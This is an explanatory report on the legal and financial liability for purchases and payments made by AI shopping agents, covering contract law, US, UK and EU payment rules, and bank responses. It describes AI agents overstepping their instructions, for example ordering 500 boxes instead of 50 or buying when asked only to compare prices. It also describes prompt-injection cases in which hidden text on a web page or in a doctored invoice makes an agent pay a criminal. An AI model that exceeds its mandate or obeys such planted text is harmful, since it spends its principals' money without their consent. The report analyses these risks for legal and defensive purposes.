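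The security company Netcraft tested AI output on questions about the login pages of large banks and retailers. In *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, Netcraft reports that malicious links made up 1.7% of the output. This is lower than Podqi's figure, but the two tests used different questions, and Podqi also counted sites that sold knockoffs.

In the Russell & Bromley case, people followed the links and paid. An AI agent with permission to buy could have reached the same shops and paid without anyone seeing the odd web address or the 80% discount. Who would bear the loss in that hypothetical case depends on payment law. In Project Vend, an AI agent did lose money through its own deals, but Anthropic's staff were deliberately testing it.

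### Why these numbers are not a failure rate

None of these figures gives the share of real purchases that go wrong. Researchers usually create situations in which an agent might fail, because waiting for failures to happen naturally would take too long. Estimating how often shoppers would lose money also requires knowing how often those situations occur in real use.

If an agent bought fake deals at the 37% rate from the Christmas test and encountered one on one shopping trip in 1,000, it would make 37 such purchases per 100,000 trips. If it encountered one on one trip in 50, it would make 740. The experiment does not show which frequency is closer to the truth. The frequency probably depends on whether the agent searches the whole web or only a few known shops.

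Counting complaints would not show how often agents go wrong. Providers, merchants and card issuers each hold only part of the evidence, and many people never report a poor choice or a price that was a few dollars too high. A useful count would need the total number of agent purchases, a check of a random sample of them, and a separate figure for each kind of failure.

Comparisons with ordinary card fraud are also easy to get wrong. Fraud rates usually measure stolen money as a share of all card spending, including the vast number of payments that no criminal targeted. They leave out purchases that the cardholder authorised and later regretted. A fair comparison would be between fraud losses per $100 that agents spent and per $100 that people spent online, for similar goods. Counting losses per order could mislead, because the average agent order on Forter's network was more than twice the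 size of a direct purchase.

People also click on the first result, pay too much and buy from fake shops, as visitors to the Russell & Bromley copies did. The main experiments here did not give people and agents the same requests and listings, so they don't show whether agents are worse.

Even if AI agents and people had the same average error rate, the agents' errors could be less varied. A thousand shoppers who use the same model may all fall for the same fake shop on the same day.

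## Is the buyer bound by a contract the AI agent should not have made?

If the café's AI agent agrees to buy $3,000 of paper cups and a spending cap blocks the payment, the supplier can still ask the café for the money. The café usually owes it if the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake, but that is much less certain if the supplier had a reason.

### Why a machine can make a contract

Courts generally judge whether people have made a contract by what their words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, not by what they privately thought. Someone who sets up a machine to deal with customers shows a willingness to accept the deals it makes. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1971 English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money. The customer accepts by putting money in, and nobody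 at the car park has to know.

The same reasoning works for software. In 2007, the English High Court held that an insurer was bound by an insurance policy even before the insurer knew the policy existed. A system had issued the policy automatically, using criteria that insurers had set. The Singapore Court of Appeal drew on this case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) when it decided that two trading programs had made valid contracts.

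Legislation confirms that programs can make contracts. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute for US states, a program can make a contract with a person or with another program. Two programs can do so "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*). The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000. In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national legislation.

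| | UETA | E-SIGN Act | UNCITRAL Model Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software make a contract that nobody reviews? | Yes (section 14) | Yes, if the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound | Yes (article 5) |
| Whose action is it? | The person's, if they acted through the software (section 9) | Other law decides | The person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed otherwise (article 7) |
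| What if there is a mistake? | A limited right to undo the order (section 10); otherwise, mainly the general law of mistake | No specific rule | An optional rule on unexpected actions (article 8) |

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted UETA. E-SIGN is federal law, so states don't need to adopt it. In its status overview of 1 September 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) lists no country that has enacted the Model Law, whereas more than 90 have enacted the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes another template, meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts.

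Section 10 of UETA offers limited help to people who use AI agents. It lets a person undo an error made while dealing with a seller's software if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A seller can avoid the rule by showing a confirmation screen, but not by excluding it in the contract.

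This right covers only errors made by people. An owner who types 500 instead of 50 on a supplier's website may be able to undo the order, but an owner whose AI agent makes the same mistake cannot use this right. If the buyer and seller agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one of them followed it, section 10 may let that party undo an error the procedure would have caught. Otherwise the general law of mistake applies.

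### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

A human purchasing manager can bind the café in three ways. Actual authority comes from the café's instructions, as the manager reasonably understands them. Apparent authority comes from what the café's own words or actions lead the supplier to believe, so the manager's claims alone are not enough. Suppose the café tells the supplier that the manager handles its orders, but privately limits the manager to 50 boxes. An order for 60 may still bind the café, because the supplier did not know about the limit. Ratification is later approval, such as when the café learns that the manager ordered too much and uses the goods anyway.

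An AI agent does not meet the usual definition of a legal agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot consent in this sense or owe the principal a duty of loyalty. Participants in a June 2026 discussion therefore saw no recognised legal framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

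### Tool or something like an employee?

Under one theory, the AI agent is the principal's tool, so whatever it does counts as the principal's act. UNCITRAL (2025) takes this view in its guide to the Model Law, which describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality." Under article 7 of the Model Law, an action can be attributed to the user even if the user did not expect it. UETA's drafters also thought of software as a tool, but they foresaw that it might one day act autonomously and that courts might then interpret the Act differently.

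The tool theory is simple, and it spares sellers from investigating what each buyer told the AI agent. It also puts the loss on someone who chose to use the agent and could have set limits. But a shopper may have little control over a model that another company built and can change overnight. Unlike an ordinary tool, an AI agent also has to interpret requests.

The other theory applies agency rules by analogy, without treating the software as a legal agent. A court would ask what the buyer had permitted and what the seller could reasonably believe was permitted. This fits how people use AI agents, since people give the agents instructions and expect them to stay within limits.

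The analogy has two weak points. First, a human who places an order without authority may have to compensate the seller, but an AI agent cannot. If the principal isn't bound, the seller must bear the loss or find a claim against the provider. Second, actual authority depends on how the agent reasonably understood its instructions, and for an AI agent a court might have to ask how a sensible human assistant would have read them. Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

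In a delegation chain, a court may need both the Model Law and ordinary agency law. Suppose another company runs the AI agent that buys the café's coffee. Under the Model Law, the court would first decide who used the agent for the purchase, considering who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the other company used it, the court could then apply agency law to decide whether that company had authority to bind the café.

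### An order for 500 boxes instead of 50

Suppose the café owner asks an AI agent to buy 50 boxes of paper cups at $6 each. The agent orders 500, so the bill is $3,000 instead of $300.

If the AI agent is a tool, the order counts as the café's own, and the café needs a legal reason to undo it, most likely mistake. Under US contract law, a buyer can generally undo a contract over its own serious mistake if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The buyer must not have taken on the risk of that mistake, and the supplier would probably argue that the café did so by letting software place orders unsupervised.

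Under agency rules, the AI agent had no actual authority to buy 500 boxes, so the supplier would have to rely on apparent authority and would normally have to prove it. If the buyer instead claimed that the order was a mistake, the buyer would have to prove the mistake.

| Facts | AI agent as a tool | Agency rules by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The café is a new customer, and 500 boxes is a normal order for this supplier | The café is probably bound | The café is bound if its conduct, such as giving the agent its trade account, made the order look authorised |
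| The café has ordered 50 boxes a month for two years | The café may escape if the supplier knew or, under some laws, should have known | The supplier may struggle to show apparent authority |
| The supplier received a mandate for only 50 boxes | The café has a strong claim of mistake | The agent had no authority to buy 500 |
| The owner typed 500 by accident when instructing the agent | The café is bound unless it can rely on mistake | The agent had actual authority, so the result is the same |
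| The café discovers the error and uses all 500 boxes | The café has to pay | The café has ratified the order and has to pay |

The theories usually lead to the same result because both depend heavily on what the seller knew. They are most likely to differ when the café is a new customer. In that case, the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake, but the café may not have done anything to make the agent look authorised.

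In a smaller overrun from Clifford Chance's notes, a shopper sets a maximum of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202. A seller that can't see the limit would notice nothing odd about an order for £202, so the shopper would probably have to pay under either theory. A signed mandate could protect the shopper by showing the seller the limit before it accepts the order.

The Model Law's optional article 8 would prevent the supplier from relying on the order for 500 boxes if the café could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the café did not expect it. The first condition could be hard to meet. AI agents are known to make mistakes, and many providers warn about this, so a supplier could argue that the café should have expected some errors. The café still seems to have a better case with a tenfold error in a simple quantity than it would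 with a slightly wrong colour.

A confirmation step may not help if only the software that made the mistake reads it. Suppose the supplier's website displays "500 boxes, $3,000" and the AI agent confirms. A court might well consider that a sufficient chance to correct the order if the supplier could not tell that it was dealing with an AI agent. If the supplier could tell, sending an unusually large order to the owner for approval would be a sensible precaution. An owner who had personally approved a screen showing 500 boxes would have a weaker case for escaping the contract.

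The provider may have had the best chance to notice the mismatch, because its software had both the owner's request and the order, and a simple check could have compared the quantities. But the provider is not normally a party to the sale, so the supplier would still seek payment from the café. The café could then try to recover its loss from the provider. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law, and Goodwin expects them to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

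A shopper who receives blue underwear instead of trousers has a weaker case against the seller than the café does. The seller saw an ordinary order and had no reason to suspect a mistake, so the shopper is probably bound under either theory. Consumers in the EU and UK can often avoid this dispute because they can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The café, as a business, does not have that right. Any refund rights under payment law are separate.

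### *Quoine*: what does a seller know if its software made the deal?

If the supplier's software accepted the order for 500 boxes automatically, perhaps nobody at the supplier knew about it. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine*, which involved the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether.

Quoine ran a trading platform. In April 2017, an oversight during a password change cut its own trading program off from outside market prices, and the program stopped placing new orders. As the remaining orders ran out, the platform's software calculated that two traders might not be able to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

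That offer came from a trading company called B2C2. Its program normally set prices using other orders on the platform. When there were too few, it used a price that its programmer had chosen, 10 bitcoins for one ether, which was roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth around 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

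Quoine argued that the two traders had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, that mistake could help Quoine only if B2C2 had known about it, or should have known and had behaved unconscionably. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until each trade. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

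The trial judge had found that the programmer chose the price mainly to keep the program running and did not see such trades as a real possibility. The majority upheld the trades, so Quoine was liable for cancelling them. The majority refused to consider what the parties would have agreed on a trading floor, because they had chosen to trade through software. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have allowed the trades to be undone, because he thought any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error.

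The majority's approach would favour the cup supplier. The supplier's programmer probably did not design the software to exploit tenfold errors, and an employee who noticed the odd quantity while packing the boxes would have noticed too late, after the contract was made. The café would have a better case if someone at the supplier had learned of such errors earlier and left the software running to profit from them.

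*Quoine* is harder to apply to a seller that uses a language model, which can respond differently to the same request. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose knowledge should count in that case. The model's developer probably knows nothing about the café. The seller that runs the model seems a better choice, and the judgment mentions the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm." UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on states of mind but left the matter to judges. Asking what the seller should have known, as article 8 does, would probably work better for these systems than looking for a programmer's intention.

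### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal considered false information from an airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the airline's website, the airline did not give the discount after travel.

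Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave. The tribunal read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision supports the view that a company cannot deny responsibility for what its software does, but it does not settle the case of the 500 boxes. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for carelessly giving false information, not for a contract that the chatbot had made, and other courts do not have to follow the decision. Air Canada had also put the chatbot on its own website, whereas the café uses an AI agent that another company designed and runs.

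### No court has yet decided the point

No published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether a buyer must honour a purchase an AI agent made against instructions. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent in November 2025, but the dispute concerns access to Amazon's website. The law firm Linklaters still lists authority to contract and liability for purchases outside an agent's scope among the open legal questions. Participants in the June 2026 roundtable expected lawsuits soon, including over agents that run up large costs while pursuing a legitimate goal. Several thought existing law could adapt, as it had to automated trading.

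Businesses can agree on their own rules instead of waiting for a court to decide. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of such terms, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. The café and its supplier could, for example, agree that any order above 100 boxes needs confirmation from a named person. A shopper buying from an unfamiliar website has no comparable chance to negotiate.

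## What does payment law say when software sends the money?

Under contract law, the café may owe its supplier for 500 boxes of cups, but payment law determines whether a bank has to refund money that has already left the café's account. That usually depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. Legislators wrote these rules for people who pay for things themselves or let another person pay for them.

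Which law applies also depends on the method of payment. In the United States, one federal law covers a $500 purchase if a shopper pays from a bank account, and another covers it if they use a credit card. If a business sends the $500 by bank transfer, state law applies.

### US bank transfers and debit cards

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers who pay electronically from a bank account, including with a debit card. The detailed rules are in Regulation E. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces its definition of an unauthorised transfer, which has three conditions:

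- A person other than the consumer initiates the transfer.
- That person has no actual authority to do so.
- The consumer receives no benefit from the transfer.

If a transfer meets all three conditions, the consumer's loss is capped. Someone who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that, the cap rises to $500. Consumers have 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer after the bank sends the statement that shows it. If they miss that deadline, they may be liable for any later losses that a report would have prevented. In a lawsuit, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer.

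A large exception covers people to whom the consumer has given an "access device", which the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines as a card, code or other means of access to the account. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, applies the exception to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is then "fully liable" unless they had already told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers.

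Suppose a shopper lends their brother a debit card to buy $90 headphones, and he spends $900. The shopper loses $900. If a thief had spent the same amount and the shopper had reported it promptly, they would have lost only $50.

Goodwin treats AI agents like the brother. It considers the law between customers and banks largely settled. On its reading, customers who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures.

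### Is an AI agent a "person" under Regulation E?

Goodwin is probably right about most transfers, but the wording leaves some room for argument. Regulation E, as published in the legal database Lexaris, defines a "person" as a natural person or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so the exception for a person with access cannot apply to the software itself.

This helps the shopper less than it might seem, because a transfer must also have been initiated by a "person" to count as unauthorised. There are three candidates for that person.

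If the AI agent is only a tool, the shopper initiated the transfer by using it, so the transfer is not unauthorised. This seems the natural reading when the agent runs on the shopper's own computer, or when the shopper approves each purchase with a fingerprint.

The provider is another candidate, since a company is an organisation. But the shopper has normally given it access to the account, so the exception applies and the shopper bears the loss.

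The shopper's best argument is that a criminal initiated the transfer. If hidden text on a web page made the agent pay, the criminal arguably used the agent as an instrument, and the shopper never gave the criminal access to anything. The CFPB's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device through fraud. The bank would reply that the criminal never obtained the device, because it stayed with the agent. No published decision appears to settle the point.

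The wording is also unclear when a shopper asks an agent only to compare prices and it buys something. The exception in the regulation mentions only furnishing access. The commentary describes a consumer who furnishes access and also grants authority to make transfers, but this shopper granted no such authority. The bank could therefore rely on the regulation and the shopper on the commentary.

Consumers could also benefit from a rule that lets customers end their liability for someone else's future transfers by notifying the bank. Switching the agent off in the provider's app may not be enough, since the bank might never hear of it, so a shopper who no longer trusts an agent should tell the bank too.

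The Act also bars waivers of the rights it gives customers, so a bank could not enforce a term that made them pay for every transfer involving an AI agent, including one by a thief. But if the exception for furnished access already covers the agent, the customer has no right to a refund under the Act for this rule to protect.

An AI provider might also have its own duties under Regulation E, which applies to some companies that do not hold the consumer's account, including those that issue an access device without an agreement with the consumer's bank. A provider that issued its own credential for drawing on people's bank accounts could fall under this rule, and the shopper would then have a second company to claim from.

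### Credit cards give shoppers another way out

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. But the use is authorised if the person who made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority. As with contracts, apparent authority depends on what the cardholder's conduct led others to believe. Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an AI agent that goes beyond its limits, so the authorisation rules for credit cards may protect cardholders no better than those for debit cards.

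Credit cards have the advantage of giving consumers a separate right to dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If an agent pays a fake shop and the headphones never arrive, the shopper can dispute the charge without proving that the payment was unauthorised. The shopper has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, which can take up to two billing cycles.

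The right is harder to use for the shopper who wanted blue trousers and received blue underwear, because the seller delivered what the agent ordered. The shopper could return the underwear and say they never accepted it, but state law generally lets buyers reject goods that do not match the contract, and the underwear does match it.

Goodwin warns merchants to expect such claims anyway, because a consumer who dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to describe the complaint as a problem with acceptance or delivery. If the claim succeeds, the issuer credits the consumer and in practice recovers the money from the merchant. Merchants with many chargebacks also risk penalties from their payment processors.

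### US business payments

Regulation E does not protect businesses. When the café sends a bank transfer, the main law is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. It lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code from a phone. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody at the business authorised it.

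If the café's AI agent reads a doctored invoice and sends $300 to a criminal's account, the café probably bears the loss, because the agent used the café's own credentials and passed the agreed checks. Article 4A shifts the loss to the bank if the customer can prove that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through its own systems. The café would find this hard to prove, since it set up the agent to pay invoices. Having the supplier's name on the order doesn't help much either, because a bank may normally rely on the account number alone if it does not know that the name and number belong to different people.

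The café would be better protected if it gave the bank a written instruction to pay only listed accounts. If the bank ignores that instruction, it normally cannot rely on the security procedure, as long as the instruction arrived in time and is consistent with the bank's agreement with the café. A limit that is only in the agent's settings does not restrict the bank.

### How a doctored invoice can fall between two UK rules

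The United Kingdom gives small businesses more protection. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. Customers can consent in advance, in whatever form they have agreed with the bank. The bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Customers can lose this protection if they fail, deliberately or through gross negligence, to keep their login details safe, so giving an AI agent a banking password is risky.

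A second rule covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending the money themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims who are consumers, charities or microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten employees and a small turnover or balance sheet). According to Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim. Banks can deduct up to £100 and can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent. The rule applies only to bank transfers within the UK, not to card or stablecoin payments.

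*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute, a London security think tank, gives an example that tests both rules. In the example, a microbusiness has an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A criminal emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details. The agent follows the text and sends the money, and the owner never sees the payment.

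The business would first argue that the payment was unauthorised, because it had agreed to let the agent pay suppliers and the criminal was not one. The bank would answer that the business knowingly authorised the agent to settle invoices, and that the agent made this payment under that authority. RUSI points out that permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is different from wide discretion to choose recipients, and that the rules do not make clear which of these a customer consents to when setting up an agent. The business has a good case if it gave only the narrower permission, but the bank's case is better if the business told the agent to pay whatever invoices came in.

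If the payment was authorised, the business would turn to the fraud reimbursement rule. The rule's definition requires the criminal to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying. Microenterprises count as consumers for this purpose, but this case might not meet the definition because the criminal deceived software and the owner knew nothing about it.

For a £900 invoice, the result could be any of these:

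| How the bank or a court treats the payment | What the business gets back |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised | Normally the full £900 |
| Authorised push payment fraud | At least £800, with each bank bearing half |
| Authorised, but not that kind of fraud | Nothing under either rule |

The last outcome would require the bank to win two arguments that are hard to reconcile. It would have to argue that the payment was authorised because the agent's decision counts as the customer's own, and that no reimbursement is due because deceiving the agent did not deceive the customer. A company can only be deceived through someone or something acting for it. If a company's bookkeeper had fallen for the invoice, the bank would be unlikely to object that only the bookkeeper was deceived.

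The bank could reply that software, unlike a bookkeeper, has no mind that can be deceived. English criminal law had a similar difficulty until the Fraud Act 2006, under which a person can make a false representation to a machine. That Act does not govern reimbursement, but it is some evidence that the distinction between deceiving people and machines is a poor basis for deciding who has suffered a fraud. A microbusiness could also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable and is not confined to the strict legal position.

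Banks and customers might also disagree about gross negligence. UK banks often check whether the name on an account matches the one the payer entered, and warn the payer if it does not. If an AI agent received the warning and paid anyway, the bank could argue that the owner was grossly negligent in leaving the decision to software.

The underlying scam is common. Invoice and mandate scams cost UK victims £41.3 million in 2025, according to UK Finance figures cited in *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026). (A mandate scam redirects a regular payment; it has nothing to do with AP2's signed mandates.) About £28 million of the loss came from business and other non-personal accounts. The figures cover such scams in general, and losses fell 4% from the year before, so they are not evidence that AI agents have made the problem worse.

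### Why EU authentication rules strain advance delegation

EU law also makes authorisation depend on the payer's consent, but AI agents run into difficulty earlier, when the bank checks who is paying. UK and EU rules generally require strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. The bank must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

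For online payments, the check must also be tied to the amount and the payee, which is called dynamic linking. The customer sees both before approving. The approval produces a code that works only for that amount and payee, so the code fails if a criminal changes the payee afterwards.

Dynamic linking works well when a person approves a finished order, such as €89 to a particular shop, but badly when they tell an AI agent to spend up to €150 on headphones at any good shop. The bank can't tie the code to an exact amount and payee because neither is known when the person gives the instruction. By the time the agent has found both, the person may not be available to approve the payment.

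Current EU rules have some flexibility, but most of it depends on fixing the payee or the amount in advance:

| Existing rule | What the customer or bank needs | How an AI agent might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on a card | The payee and a maximum for the bank to set aside | Hold €200 for one shop, then pay €199 |
| Batch of payments | The total and the list of payees | Pay four suppliers after one approval |
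| Trusted payee | A payee that the customer has put on a list with the bank | Pay the usual coffee roaster |
| Small payment | At most €30, until the payments since the last check pass €100 in total or five in number, depending on which limit the bank uses | Buy paper cups for €20 |

The gold sneaker purchase in AP2 would arguably fit the first row, because the shopper had already named one merchant and a maximum amount. None of these rules suits an agent that can spend €150 at any shop it chooses.

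Freshfields suggests that a bank could issue a token, limited in time and scope, to show that the customer had passed an earlier check. The agent could then present the token when it pays. But the firm notes that no current rule explicitly provides for authentication that a human does not initiate. Under EU law, if the bank did not require strong customer authentication and the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. A bank that accepts such a token therefore takes a risk, and a cautious bank may decline the payment.

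### The new EU Payment Services Regulation

The EU is replacing most of its current payment rules, which date from 2015. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The regulation was not yet law in early November because the European Parliament still had to vote on the text. The chair of the responsible committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the Council's text without changes, so the wording is unlikely to change much.

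When a streaming service charges a card each month, the merchant starts the payment and the customer does not have to authenticate it. Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the Council's text does not allow an AI agent's purchases to be treated as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) in the same way. A customer who tells an agent "buy me this" has started the payment. The text also requires the customer to give permission to the merchant under an agreement between them, whereas the principal of an AI agent usually gives permission to the agent. And the exemption from authentication applies only if the payer has no involvement in the payment.

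A standing permission given to the merchant would still work. The café could let its roaster charge for beans every week, and would authenticate once if it set this up online with its payment provider involved. This would not help an agent meant to look for a cheaper roaster. Berryman adds that card messages can carry a label for payments of this kind, but the label shows only what the sender calls the payment and does not affect the legal test.

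The regulation also gives consumers a new right to a refund, subject to conditions, when a criminal impersonates their payment provider, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The café would not qualify for a refund after paying a doctored invoice, because the criminal impersonated a supplier and the café is not a consumer. A check that the payee's name matches the account would be more useful. Banks in the euro area have had to offer one since October 2025, but it prevents the fraud only if a mismatch stops the payment.

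Companies that supply payment technology could also be liable if they fail to support strong customer authentication, under the April compromise text of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They would be liable for direct financial damage up to the amount of the payment. The provider of an AI agent with a wallet might be one of these companies, depending on how its service works, but the rule would not make it liable for the agent choosing a poor product.

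### Three kinds of failure under three sets of rules

The table shows how these rules apply to a consumer whose purchase goes wrong. "Settled" means the answer under these rules is fairly clear, "arguable" means both sides have a plausible case, and "uncovered" means payment law provides no refund. The UK and EU columns assume a bank transfer.

| What went wrong | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
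|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over the shopper's account with the provider and has the AI agent pay | Settled: unauthorised, so the loss caps apply | Settled: a refund, unless the shopper was grossly negligent | Settled: a refund, unless the shopper was grossly negligent |
| The AI agent buys something when the shopper asked it only to compare prices | Arguable: the shopper gave access but no authority to pay | Arguable: the shopper has the better case, having consented to no payment | Arguable: the shopper has the better case, having consented to no payment |
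| Hidden text makes the AI agent pay a criminal | Bank transfer: arguable, but the bank has the better case. Credit card: settled in the shopper's favour if nothing arrives | Arguable under both the consent rule and the fraud rule | Arguable whether the shopper consented; uncovered if they did |
| The purchase is authorised but wrong | Bank transfer: uncovered. Credit card: arguable, but weak | Uncovered | Uncovered |

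The shopper may have rights outside payment law, such as the EU and UK right to cancel an online purchase. Even where payment law is clear, the outcome depends on proof, which may exist only in the provider's logs.

### Are the existing consent rules enough?

Some participants in Clifford Chance's June 2026 roundtable expected existing law to adapt, arguing that legal questions about intermediaries are much older than software. In their view, liability for consumer purchases is fairly clear if the person defined the agent's mandate in advance, and businesses can divide the risk by contract. A well-drafted mandate would settle many later questions about who should pay.

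People have long consented to payments in advance, as when they set up a standing order for rent, and UK law expressly allows consent to a series of payments. Through open banking, UK customers can also approve a payee and spending limits once and let a licensed company send the individual payments.

These precedents support only part of the argument, because in each the customer knows who will receive the money, and AI agents are most useful when the customer doesn't know. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) lists instructions people might give an agent, including paying every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order and booking the cheapest journey that meets a set of preferences. A bank could check the invoice payments against a list. To check the booking, it would have to decide whether the customer wanted, for example, an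 hour's connection in an unfamiliar airport.

Participants in the roundtable similarly worried that it would become much less clear what customers had agreed to, because they expected people to instruct agents more and more through open-ended conversation. They largely dismissed disclosures as a remedy because people do not read them. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, expects new rules on both consent and liability, and regards strong customer authentication as a poor fit for agents that make many payments. In the United States, lawyers who spoke to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* thought that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Their view is hard to reconcile with Goodwin's view that the law between customers and banks is largely settled.

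Applying clear consent rules would also require evidence of what the shopper had agreed to. Panellists at a US banking conference in November 2026 discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A signed mandate would help if banks received it with the payment.

British regulators first asked whether they needed new rules and are now preparing some. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would consider whether payment regulation needed to change for AI agents. Payment Expert (2026) saw this as a notable step beyond the FCA's usual practice of applying existing rules to new technology. The Mills Review, written for the FCA, then recommended a trusted framework for agents in finance, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. By October the FCA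 was planning a framework to cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The Treasury has also signalled that its wider reform of payment law will address payments by agents.

Authentication rules may change first. A joint response by the FCA and the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) describes a plan to take strong customer authentication out of detailed technical standards and put parts of it into the FCA's own rules and guidance. The FCA could then adapt the requirements to AI agents more quickly than the EU can amend a regulation.

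In the meantime, banks have to decide for themselves how to handle these payments. In guidance from November 2026, the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities would follow if they did. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should also work out how to recognise an agent, what it may do and how customers can get help. The guidance does not settle who bears the loss from RUSI's doctored invoice.

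A narrow amendment could settle that case by extending the fraud reimbursement rule to deception of software that acts for a customer, much as the Fraud Act covers false representations to machines. Banks would have reason to object. Freshfields warns that their total exposure could be significant because agents can authorise so many payments so quickly. Some participants in the roundtable were also concerned that banks will bear the costs because regulators can reach them much more easily than technology companies. Under the current 50:50 split, the two banks would share the loss on the invoice, and the company whose AI agent followed the hidden text would pay nothing unless the banks had a contract with it.

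## Where are banks, shops and card networks putting the losses?

Payment law leaves several questions about AI agents open, and companies are acting before courts answer them. A bank can write into its terms that the customer pays for an agent's mistakes. A card network can decide which complaints lead to a refund, and a shop can refuse to deal with agents.

### The US banks in autumn 2026

Meta launched its assistant Muse in September 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase was the first large bank to respond. On its third-quarter results call, the bank said it would block AI agents from customers' accounts because thousands of "rogue agents" might appear. It will keep outside agents out until it finishes building its own protective tools.

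Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorised. It also wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Citi said outside agents may not log in or carry out transactions, although customers can still give some companies read-only access to their account information. By 19 October, four of the biggest US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

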